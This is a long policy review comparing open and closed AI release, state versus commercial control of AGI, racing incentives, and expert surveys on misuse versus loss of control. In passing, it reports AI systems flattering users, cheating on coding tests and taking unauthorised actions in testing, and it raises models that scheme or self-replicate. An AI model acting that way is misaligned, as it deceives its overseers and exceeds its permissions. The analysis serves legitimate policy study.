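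It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI's measurement of six to ten months for most of 2025 suggests it is, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from three months to four. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. The most important question about 2026 is whether open models will repeat those jumps. Neither estimate answers this, and AISI says its results can't predict it. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August puts the model at about the level of early 2026, before the jumps.

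A lag this short also weakens the idea that the first builder decides everything. If the gap stayed the same, the world would have an open AGI within a year, even if the first company to build one guarded it perfectly. So a survey respondent might give an open-source project a 5% chance of being *first* and still think AGI will very likely become open soon afterwards.

### A laboratory trial with novices

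Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that almost every AI leader its reporters ask in private names an engineered pathogen as their worst fear. Hacking tests provide little evidence about this risk, because making a pathogen takes practical laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work in biology, some with language models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. The groups did not differ significantly on the main measure.

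This supports the view that information isn't the main obstacle, at least for novices using those models. But the trial is small for ruling out an increase in a rare outcome. If 5% of unaided novices succeed and the two groups are equal in size, a trial of 153 people has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 20%. It would probably miss a rise to 10%, which would mean twice as many capable attackers.

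The trial also can't show what models from 2026 would do, or how much they would help someone with a few years of training, who may be the likelier attacker. No published trial has repeated it with newer models. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of open weights either, which would require comparing a closed model with working safeguards to an open model with none. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and warned that people who host an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are. It is unknown whether the extra answers would help anyone in a laboratory.

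### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues argue that release need not be either fully open or fully closed. They propose that developers test each model against specific threats and publish the weights only if credible evidence shows that the risks are manageable. Most models would probably pass. Developers could share a more dangerous model with vetted researchers if it has clear scientific value, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. They could also let researchers use the model in a controlled environment without giving them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of open access.

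Z.ai tried a brief version of this in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. A two-week delay helps anyone who can patch quickly, but whoever downloads the model can remove any refusals the company added in that time.

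The main difficulty with tiers is that a developer can't take back a dangerous model after releasing it, but can still release a withheld model later if it turns out to be harmless. This favours waiting when the evidence is unclear, even if release looks slightly better on average. Testers also see only what a model can do with the tools and effort they have. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its methods to them, and users have years to do better. The decision therefore depends on what people will eventually get the model to do, which nobody can test beforehand.

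Waiting also deprives defenders and researchers of a useful model, and another developer may publish a similar one anyway. In 2025 Anthropic said that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's R1 was freely available at the time and, according to Özcan and colleagues, scored higher on general benchmarks, though those don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk tests. One company's caution achieves little in such a case. Tiers would work much better if all the leading developers used them, but so far they are voluntary.

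### Findings that would change minds

The most useful single study would be a larger laboratory trial that gave novices and people with some biology training a 2026 open model without safeguards, and compared them with people using a closed model or only the internet. If the open model made little difference, opponents of release would have a much weaker case on biological weapons. If it doubled the success rate, advocates could no longer say that the need for materials and practical skill is enough of a barrier.

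Opponents of open release should also reconsider if someone builds safeguards that survive attempts to remove them. Researchers are working on models that resist retraining and on ways to erase dangerous knowledge from models, but both are at an early stage. A convincing test would give skilled attackers months and a large budget to try to undo the protection.

Investigators of hacking cases could record which models criminals used and whether a closed model would have refused the same requests. The case for open release would be weaker if attacks regularly followed the release of new open models and defenders couldn't patch in time. If defenders instead used open models to fix weaknesses faster than criminals exploited them, that would suggest that release lowers the risk.

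Aguirre's argument about control needs a different test, such as whether an open model can pay for its own servers and keep copies of itself running without human help. If the best open models repeatedly failed, early releases would look safer, but that wouldn't show whether an AGI would fail too. The claim that openness spreads power would be hard to defend if everyone could download an AGI but only a few companies could afford to run it at scale.

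## Arguments about military, state and commercial control

Someone who wants to keep a dangerous model away from criminals still has to decide which organisation to trust with it, because whoever holds the weights decides what the system does and for whom. Much of the argument about militaries and companies concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, because whoever controls it might be able to overpower everyone else.

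### The case against a military or state project

A military project would probably be secret, so outside researchers couldn't test the system, and legislators and journalists would learn little about it. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that any race to AGI rewards secrecy, because rivals copy good research ideas, and that secrecy hinders the public debate that good legislation needs. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, worries in his essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that failures are more likely to go unnoticed in closed settings than in a product with millions of users.

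An army also wants a system that follows orders. A ruler who uses the state against his opponents currently needs thousands of officials to cooperate, and some of them will resign or talk to the press. Barak imagines a tax authority staffed by AI systems that would never do either. He doesn't think developers can fix this by giving the systems a conscience, because a model in a classified facility has only the information its users give it and often couldn't tell whether it was helping with a power grab, and because military users will press for models that refuse less.

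Better alignment doesn't remove this danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the risks of misalignment and misuse may even be negatively correlated. Evidence that AGI will be easy to control is a reason to worry less about misalignment but more about misuse by its owner.

If a rival government's leaders think AGI will bring a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world, they have a reason to sabotage or bomb the project before it succeeds, even without knowing what the system is for. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how serious this risk is. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, fears that the strategic balance could shift within weeks, whereas the Cold War powers had years to develop doctrines and hotlines. James Fearon, a political scientist,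 thinks AGI won't make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker couldn't test a perfect first strike in the real world and the defender could use decoys or keep its control systems off any network.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident than Fearon, because AI might make it much easier to find submarines and missiles. Even if Fearon is right, a government may attack because it wrongly thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it, a risk that Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses.

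A rival could also attack a company's data centre first if it expected the government to take the centre over. So the risk of a first strike is a reason against having the military build AGI only if a military project would look more threatening to the rival than a company the military could take over.

The last objection is that one group of leaders could take power and keep it. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a faction that uses a controllable superintelligence to disable its competitors and impose its values on later generations. They doubt that checks on power could prevent this even in the best-established democracies, especially if the same people commanded the armed forces. They suggest that an international body including several military powers should hold the system, so that each power could threaten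 to retaliate if another tried to seize it.

### The case for a state project

Security against theft is probably the best argument for state control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level means withstanding the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. They report that observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and they think a few months of quick fixes wouldn't get a company to level four. Brundage cites RAND research that found companies were years away from reliable protection against such attackers, though they expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. These assessments date from 2025.

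The risk of theft is a clearer reason for the state to protect a company than to own it. A government can vet a company's staff, guard its buildings and share what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers without taking the company over. Brundage assumes that governments will increasingly give this kind of help.

Governments also have legal powers that companies lack, such as requiring inspections, forcing firms to merge and punishing anyone who evades a ban. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think a state or international organisation is more likely than a company to use AI for the general good, provided it has adequate checks and balances, but they have serious doubts about the existing ones.

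Merging the companies would end the race between them. The managers of a single national project could postpone a risky step without losing customers to a domestic rival. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on, calls this ability to stop "capability restraint". In his simplified model, development is safe while a developer's most capable system stays within the range the developer can handle. Tests can show that the next system will fall outside that range, but they are of little use to a developer that can't stop. Much safety research consists of such tests, so that developer loses much of the benefit of the research.

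A national project wouldn't remove foreign competitors, though. A government that had set one up to beat China would find it hard to slow down, because it would still want to win, and China might respond with a larger project of its own. State control helps more if the leading governments already want to slow down together, because they would have fewer projects to inspect. Brundage thinks inspectors could track the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, since only a few companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide. Tracking the chips wouldn't be enough to show how they were being used.

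### The case against the commercial route

A company collects the revenue from a powerful system but bears only part of the harm. Barak describes this problem in ordinary software, where a security flaw costs the developer nothing until someone exploits it, and even then other people often bear the losses. New features bring in money more directly than security does, so developers put more work into them.

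Competition can make this worse. Brundage notes that in 2025 companies typically allowed between a few days and a few weeks for outside testing before a release, while two years earlier they sometimes held a model back for many months. He argues that more efficient testing can't be the whole explanation, because companies would then also be catching more of the known or easily discovered faults before release, and they weren't. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Anthropic's coding tool cheated on programming problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did.

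The other objection is about accountability. Cass-Beggs and da Mota imagine five companies with superintelligences of similar strength, each run by a chief executive and a few close colleagues. These people care less about national power than politicians do, but some are reckless or hold extreme views, and voters can't remove them. Governments either leave the companies alone or, along with their armies, become the companies' clients. They therefore want democratic states to take control of the companies before any of them develops superintelligence. This would replace the danger of an unaccountable executive with that of a state that is too powerful. They accept that the line between company and state may blur, because a company with a powerful enough system could control the government, and a government with one could run much of the economy.

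### The defence of commercial builders

Customers can leave a commercial developer, and regulators can fine it. The flattering version of GPT-4o also supports the case for commercial control, because the fault came to light and OpenAI withdrew that version. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect buyers to prefer reliable systems, and they note that one accident can turn the public against a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for American nuclear power. But if every firm suffers for one firm's accident, the careless firm bears only part of the harm. Punishment after a failure also helps only if customers and regulators are still able to act.

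Competing companies can also limit one another's power. A government that distrusts one supplier can use another, and employees who object to a decision can move to a competitor. Releasing models openly would extend this check to everyone. The check weakens if one company pulls far ahead, which could happen if it automates its research first and has the computing power to exploit that.

Barak argues for continuing "iterative deployment", in which companies release each generation of models widely and learn from what happens, because products reveal faults early. Some people would restrict the strongest models to national security and AI research. Barak replies that these are the riskiest uses, so a company that trusts a model to train its successor should also be able to make a version safe enough for the public. He accepts that a product with a billion users faces different attacks from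 a system inside a laboratory.

His argument works best for faults that appear in everyday use, which wouldn't expose a system that behaved well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Barak thinks current models fail by misreading a task or cheating at it, not by secretly pursuing an unrelated goal, but he doesn't rule out that more capable ones will scheme. Customers also can't find faults in an unreleased model, and agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have already taken unauthorised actions during training and testing.

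### Why both developers race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between working carefully and cutting safety work to go faster. They could be companies or governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give these payoffs as the view of people who favour racing, with higher numbers being better:

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
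| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by being cautious. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which follows from several assumptions.

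Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the assumption that coming first is worth much more than coming second. A small lead may not let the winner dominate anyone, and the loser can steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. If a developer that raced alone got a payoff of 2.9 instead of 4, and its cautious rival got 2.1 instead of 0, caution would be the better choice whatever the other developer did.

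Another assumption is that each developer chooses once, without affecting the other's choice. In practice they can watch each other, make agreements and respond to cheating. If A expects B to copy whatever it does, A is choosing between outcomes worth 3 and 2. Such responses are central to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing, because they think a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race too.

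The table also leaves out the possibility that racing produces a system that nobody can control. A government that races to avoid domination by a foreign power gains nothing if its own system takes over. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for the dangers of a race by cutting the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, but this doesn't change anyone's choice, since 1 is still better than 0. They mention in a footnote that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, then set the point aside.

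Including it can change the game. Suppose an uncontrollable system is worth −10 to *both* developers, because it wouldn't spare the one that had been careful. Suppose also that the chance of building one is zero if both are cautious, 10% if one races and 20% if both do. These figures are invented. A lone racer can then expect 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−10) = 2.6. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

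| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −1, B gets 2.6 |
| A races | A gets 2.6, B gets −1 | A gets −0.4, B gets −0.4 |

A developer now does better by being cautious if its rival is cautious (3 against 2.6), but still does better by racing if its rival races (−0.4 against −1). Once both are cautious, neither wants to start racing, but each has to trust the other to stay cautious. Inspections would therefore help more here than in the first game, where a developer would want to race even if it were sure its rival was cautious.

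The better choice depends heavily on the probability of disaster. If the chance of disaster when both sides race is above 25%, caution becomes the better choice even against a racing rival. If the chance when only one side races is below about 7%, racing is again the better choice against a cautious rival. Two governments that agree about everything except the risk of losing control can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to race.

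### Workshops and commissioned papers

Three recent projects brought specialists together to discuss these dangers, but none counted how many held each opinion. The organisers chose the participants, and the two workshop reports use vague phrases such as "several participants". Both workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids revealing who made a remark.

The larger workshop took place in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025, with about 80 people from government, national security institutions, universities, industry and civil society. They included two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion. The event was funded by the Future of Life Institute, whose head, Anthony Aguirre, wants nobody to build AGI yet.

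Panellists were sceptical about a "Manhattan Project for AI". The original relied on secrecy, central control and government dominance, while AI research today is largely open, international and private. They thought a state project would be infeasible and might backfire, and they preferred that the government test models, plan for emergencies and coordinate its own agencies. A state project may be more feasible than they thought, because a government could take over companies that already have the staff and data centres. The forecasters in the IAPS study also gave a government-led project a substantial chance of coming first.

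Several panellists also said that companies, rather than governments, were driving the competition. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" strategy focuses on spreading AI through existing industries, and AGI seems to matter less in Chinese planning than in Silicon Valley. If companies are driving the competition, the payoff table describes OpenAI and Anthropic better than it describes the US and Chinese governments. However, the Federation of American Scientists reports signs that Chinese leaders are growing more concerned about advanced AI, and participants warned that governments could become more confrontational as chips become more strategically important.

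The CIGI workshop, which the Canadian government's Privy Council Office co-hosted in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, was smaller. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed scenarios that the organisers had written. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report what participants said about each:

- With rival companies holding superintelligences, they worried about weak oversight and expected governments to try to nationalise the companies.
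- With the United States and China each controlling one, they expected something like a new Cold War, with cyberattacks and a danger that one side would misjudge the other's strength and strike.
- With a single superintelligence in the United States, which they thought a company's chief executive would ultimately control, several named nuclear confrontation as the main risk. A rival might attack before the gap grew too wide. Some also mentioned a military coup inside the country.
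- With a single superintelligence in China, they identified no benefits at all, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen".

Nationality seems to have mattered to these participants at least as much as the choice between a company and a state. Several described the United States as Canada's ally. Participants at a workshop in Beijing might well have reversed the last two answers.

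In the closing session, one person said the riskiest scenarios were those in which superintelligence "was in fewest hands". The design of the scenarios partly explains this remark, because all four assumed that people could control a superintelligence, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota think is unlikely. Participants discussed the loss of control to a rogue superintelligence as a separate scenario, so the workshop gives little guidance on whether a company or a state would be more likely to lose control of one.

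The third project was a collection of five papers by Kreps and colleagues. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND, an American research organisation, commissioned the papers from six specialists in AI, international relations and national security. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks fast, visible progress would be safer than slow progress, and that AGI itself could help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. Brundage thinks fast progress is the problem, because it encourages developers to cut corners.

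Kreps assumes that governments will be able to see roughly how much computing power their rivals use and how well those rivals' models perform. She accepts that a state hoping for a temporary advantage may hide both. Racing gives governments more reason to hide this information, so her argument supports openness better than it supports speed.

Fearon worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction or carry out mass subversion than about war between great powers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control won't work, because military and civilian AI are often identical. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling the two apart. Such a cartel might reduce the danger of war while giving its members more power over everyone else.

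### The 2026 calls to pace development

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

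This is what one would expect from people who prefer mutual caution but think they would lose too much by being cautious alone. Anthropic's policy is also consistent with this. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The executives' statements support the claim that competition pushes companies to go faster than their leaders think wise. They don't show how large the danger is, or that a government would do better.

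NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill all humans. KSAT reported that current and recently departed employees of the AI laboratories spoke at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk in October. These people know the companies from the inside, but those worried enough to resign or testify aren't a representative sample of the staff.

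Others reject a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need one, and ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. The delay is a fair example of a company restraining itself after finding a specific problem, but it is weaker evidence that companies will hold back when the danger is uncertain and a competitor is about to launch. Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

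Barak raises more detailed objections to a pause, though he wants governments to keep the option of a verified one. Companies that couldn't train new models might compete even harder to sell the ones they had. Inspectors would struggle to distinguish safety research from work on capabilities, and developers might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. A pause could also protect the leading companies from challengers. That would benefit the executives calling for coordination, although it doesn't make them wrong about the risk.

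### Tighter control or wider distribution

Barak mainly worries that measures against one danger can make another worse. Fear of misuse leads people to restrict the best models to governments and trusted companies, limit what researchers publish and oppose open weights. People who fear concentrated power want wide access and more openness about how governments and laboratories use AI. He thinks either extreme would have bad results.

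One of his scenarios shows how restrictions meant to prevent misuse can lead to something close to a military race. Terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and withholds all new models from the public, so only the laboratories and the national security agencies have them. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret programme of its own. Each side hears rumours about the other, until one of them believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike.

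He would balance restriction and distribution differently for different threats. For hacking, he gives distribution at least as much weight, because AI can help a hospital or a small business install updates and watch its network around the clock. For biological weapons, he supports restrictions, mainly to allow time to improve vaccines, outbreak detection and the screening of DNA orders. In general, he wants narrow restrictions that address measurable risks.

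This rule is sensible for harms that build gradually or give some warning. It is harder to accept for a disaster that might happen before anyone has measured the risk, which is the evidence dilemma Shah and colleagues describe. Barak's employer also earns its money from wide access to its models, though he says he speaks only for himself.

Control and distribution don't always conflict. A government could restrict who uses a dangerous system while giving more people the power to inspect what its holder does with it. Barak wants courts, legislatures and the press to have strong AI models of their own for this purpose. He also suggests using AI to monitor classified work. An AI monitor could be allowed to read more secrets than any human inspector, because an overseer could erase its memory afterwards. That would answer part of the objection to secret state projects without publishing any model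 weights. The monitoring would fail if the leader under scrutiny could write the AI's instructions.

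## Questionnaires that set misuse beside loss of control

Questionnaires give counts, whereas "several participants" in a workshop report could mean three people or thirty. Since 2020, researchers have used questionnaires to ask AI safety specialists, machine-learning researchers and national-security officials about misuse and loss of control. These surveys used different definitions, deadlines and answer formats, so comparing their percentages directly is often a mistake.

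### Early surveys of risk specialists

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, separated harm that people cause from harm that AI systems cause. In August 2020 they sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents had to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and give the probability that each of these scenarios was the cause:

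- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems accidentally learn in training to seek influence, then fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a war, in which people deliberately use catastrophic weapons.
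- One or more people intentionally misuse AI, outside a war of that kind.

The median probability for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Medians can't be added to get the median of a total. Those for the three scenarios driven by AI systems sum to 37.5% at most, but the median of respondents' totals for those three was 50%. The means, which can be added, were all between 15% and 18% for the five scenarios. On average, these specialists gave 30% to 36% to misuse and war together and 45% to 54% to the three AI-driven scenarios, so they thought AI systems were the likelier cause, but not by a huge margin.

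Individual estimates varied widely around the averages. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

The definition of a catastrophe was also very broad. It covered any existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have prevented, including a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AGI would have stopped if somebody had built one. Clarke and colleagues intended to include such cases but accept that the instructions were unclear, and one respondent remembers not knowing whether to count them.

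These figures don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Respondents to this survey took the harm as given and judged its cause, whereas those in the 2009 survey were told who the builder was and estimated the chance of harm. A researcher who thought the total risk was 1% and one who thought it was 50% could have given identical answers here.

Kilian and colleagues collected separate ratings of likelihood and impact in 2022. They approached AI companies, universities, existential-risk organisations and analysts in defence and intelligence, and also recruited through online forums and conferences. Because recruitment was so open, a response rate would mean little. They received 79 sets of answers about likelihood but only 42 about impact, which many experts found harder to judge.

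Their framework has four classes of risk: misuse, accidents, structural risk and "agential" risk, which comes from AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The questionnaire covered the agential class through specific technical problems, such as an AI system seeking influence. These are the average ratings out of 100:

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 71 | 62 |
| Accidents and system failures | 68 | 74 |
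| Structural risk | 58 | 61 |
| AI misinterprets its goal or pursues it harmfully | 70 | 74 |
| AI seeks influence | 84 | 65 |

The ratings in the last column can't be read as percentages. Respondents also rated three possible arrival times for advanced AI, which were under 20 years (rated 42), 20 to 40 years (66) and over 40 years (43). Only one of these can happen, yet the ratings add up to 151. Kilian and colleagues had told people to judge each condition independently, so a 62 for misuse means only "fairly likely".

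The order of the ratings is more useful. Respondents thought system failures were more likely than misuse, and that influence-seeking AI would do more damage than either. With only 42 respondents, a gap as small as the one between 71 and 68 is weak evidence of a real difference. Newcomers to the subject also gave much more varied ratings than people with more experience, so the averages depend partly on how many newcomers took part.

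### What AI researchers worry about

Both of those surveys relied heavily on people who already studied AI risk. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed a much broader group in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, they collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues. To keep the survey short, they gave most questions to only some participants.

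They asked 1,345 people how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The options were no concern, a little, substantial and extreme. These five had the largest shares of people choosing "substantial" or "extreme":

- AI makes it easy to spread false information (86%).
- AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion (79%).
- AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%).
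- Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations (73%).
- AI worsens inequality by benefiting certain people disproportionately (71%).

At least three of the five scenarios describe people using AI against other people. The scenarios about misaligned AI ranked lower. When Grace and colleagues ranked all 11 scenarios by how much extreme concern they attracted, a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh, and systems with the wrong goals gradually reducing the role of humans in decisions came tenth.

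For other questions, participants estimated probabilities. Everyone was asked to assume "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that are better than people at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5%, and 38% of participants gave it at least 10%.

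Each participant also received one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, and 47% of people answered 10% or more. Another asked for the probability that *human inability to control* future AI systems would cause it, and 51% answered 10% or more. On the third, which was also about AI advances in general, 41% answered 10% or more. The often-quoted range of 38% to 51% comes from these questions.

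Those results can't all be taken literally, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI of any kind. Different people answered the two questions, and with groups of 1,321 and 661, the four-point gap could be due to chance. The phrase "inability to control" could also bring a specific story to mind, and people tend to find specific stories more believable. In either case, subtracting one answer from the other leaves nothing for extinction by misuse, so the survey can't show how probable researchers think that is.

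Some other answers suggest that these researchers take misalignment seriously but don't consider it the most likely problem. Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Fifty-four per cent of those asked called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But when participants judged how likely it was that leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits in 2043, the only trait with a median estimate below 50 per cent was taking actions to gain power, which many arguments about losing control depend on.

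### Why concern about misuse is not a forecast of extinction

The 73% figure is the share of respondents who were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups, not a probability. It doesn't show how likely they thought an attack was or how many people they expected it to kill. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario may worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and their data can't separate these reasons.

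Extinction by misuse requires somebody to carry out a serious attack and the attack to kill everyone:

P(extinction by misuse) = P(serious misuse) × P(extinction | serious misuse)

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that terrorists will use AI in an attack that kills thousands, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that such an attack would lead to extinction. Together these give a 0.06% chance of extinction from AI terrorism. The same expert sees a 5% chance that an AI system will permanently escape control, and a one-in-five chance that such an escape would kill everyone, which gives a 1% chance of extinction from loss of control. These figures are invented but not unreasonable. This expert would rightly name misuse as the more pressing concern for the next decade, while thinking loss of control about 17 times as likely to end in extinction.

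Combining two of the surveys gives a very rough estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI misuse. Respondents to Clarke and colleagues' survey attributed an average of 15% to 18% of AI-related existential catastrophes to misuse. If the total chance of such a catastrophe were 5%, the median answer to most of the 2023 questions, misuse would account for less than one percentage point. Adding war would bring it to between 1.5 and 1.8 points. The two surveys had different respondents and defined catastrophe differently, so the estimate only indicates the scale.

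Misuse could also be terrible without killing everyone. A dictator who used AI to stay in power for ever would fit the concern about authoritarian rulers, and some of the 2020 respondents might call this an existential catastrophe. It is much less clear that it would count as the "disempowerment of the human species", since the dictator is human. An expert who most fears a permanent dictatorship could therefore give a low answer to the extinction question and still be worried about AI.

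### The December 2024 edition

The research group AI Impacts repeated its 2023 survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the researchers emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people they had invited by mistake.

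Researchers have become somewhat more worried about extinction or severe disempowerment. On the general question, the median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%. In 2023, 47% of those who received the general question answered 10% or more, so a small increase in that share would be enough to move the median from one round number to the next. Across all three versions of the question, the share answering at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in the new survey.

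Their expectations about timing moved too. The year by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence went from 2047 to 2042.

Portfolio also reports the survey team's warning that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that supplied the addresses. The survey may therefore be missing the people with the most direct knowledge of unreleased models. It took place in December 2024, so its results can't show how researchers have reacted to the models and incidents of the past year and a half.

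### AI safety leaders

People who work on existential risk give higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

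The question did not specify AI as the cause, so a nuclear war or a pandemic would count. It also did not ask respondents to divide their estimate between misuse, misalignment and other causes. Some explained in comments what they had counted. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

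The question closest to a breakdown by cause was whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on humans using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. This problem scored 0.78 on a scale from −2 to +2, while takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight preference for less effort. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards less.

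Someone can think misaligned AI is the biggest danger and still want the next researcher to work on something else, because far more people already study misalignment. So the answers don't mean that respondents thought a human takeover was the more likely disaster. One respondent said their answers mainly reflected how neglected each problem was.

Critics of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, then sent them essays in which prominent members of that group argued for more work on human takeovers, before surveying them. They also said that other groups, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers, were underrepresented. The organisers accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the essays and that attendees'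 votes had decided which essays became prominent.

The complaint about the essays matters most for the question about effort, because a persuasive essay could easily change somebody's priorities. It matters less for the 25%, where the simpler problem is who attended the summit. Few people build a career around a danger they think is negligible, and researchers who worry mainly about present-day harms, or think AGI is a long way off, are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The median of 25% measures how worried the people working on the problem are, but we can't infer from it that everyone else would agree if they studied it.

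### National-security professionals

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who know more about adversaries than about machine learning. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, sent 350 invitations and collected 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It recruited through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 to each person who finished. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

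The Future of Life Institute supported the project and was a partner in it. Since its head opposes building AGI for now, it has an interest in results that show alarm among respondents. The think tank states that its supporters don't determine its conclusions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their recruitment probably favoured people who already thought AI was an important policy issue. This may have affected the results more than the funding did.

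Respondents ranked their top three threats from AI to US national security. Seventy-two per cent included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Humans gradually handing over decisions to AI tied for third, at 39%. Every respondent saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

Respondents put misuse first for national security as a whole, but the order of concerns changed when the questions became more specific. For military uses of AI, the top concern was that decisions would speed up beyond commanders' ability to control them. For nuclear weapons, a section answered only by people with relevant expertise, it was a false or ambiguous warning from an AI-assisted system. Either could cause a disaster by accident, without any action by an adversary.

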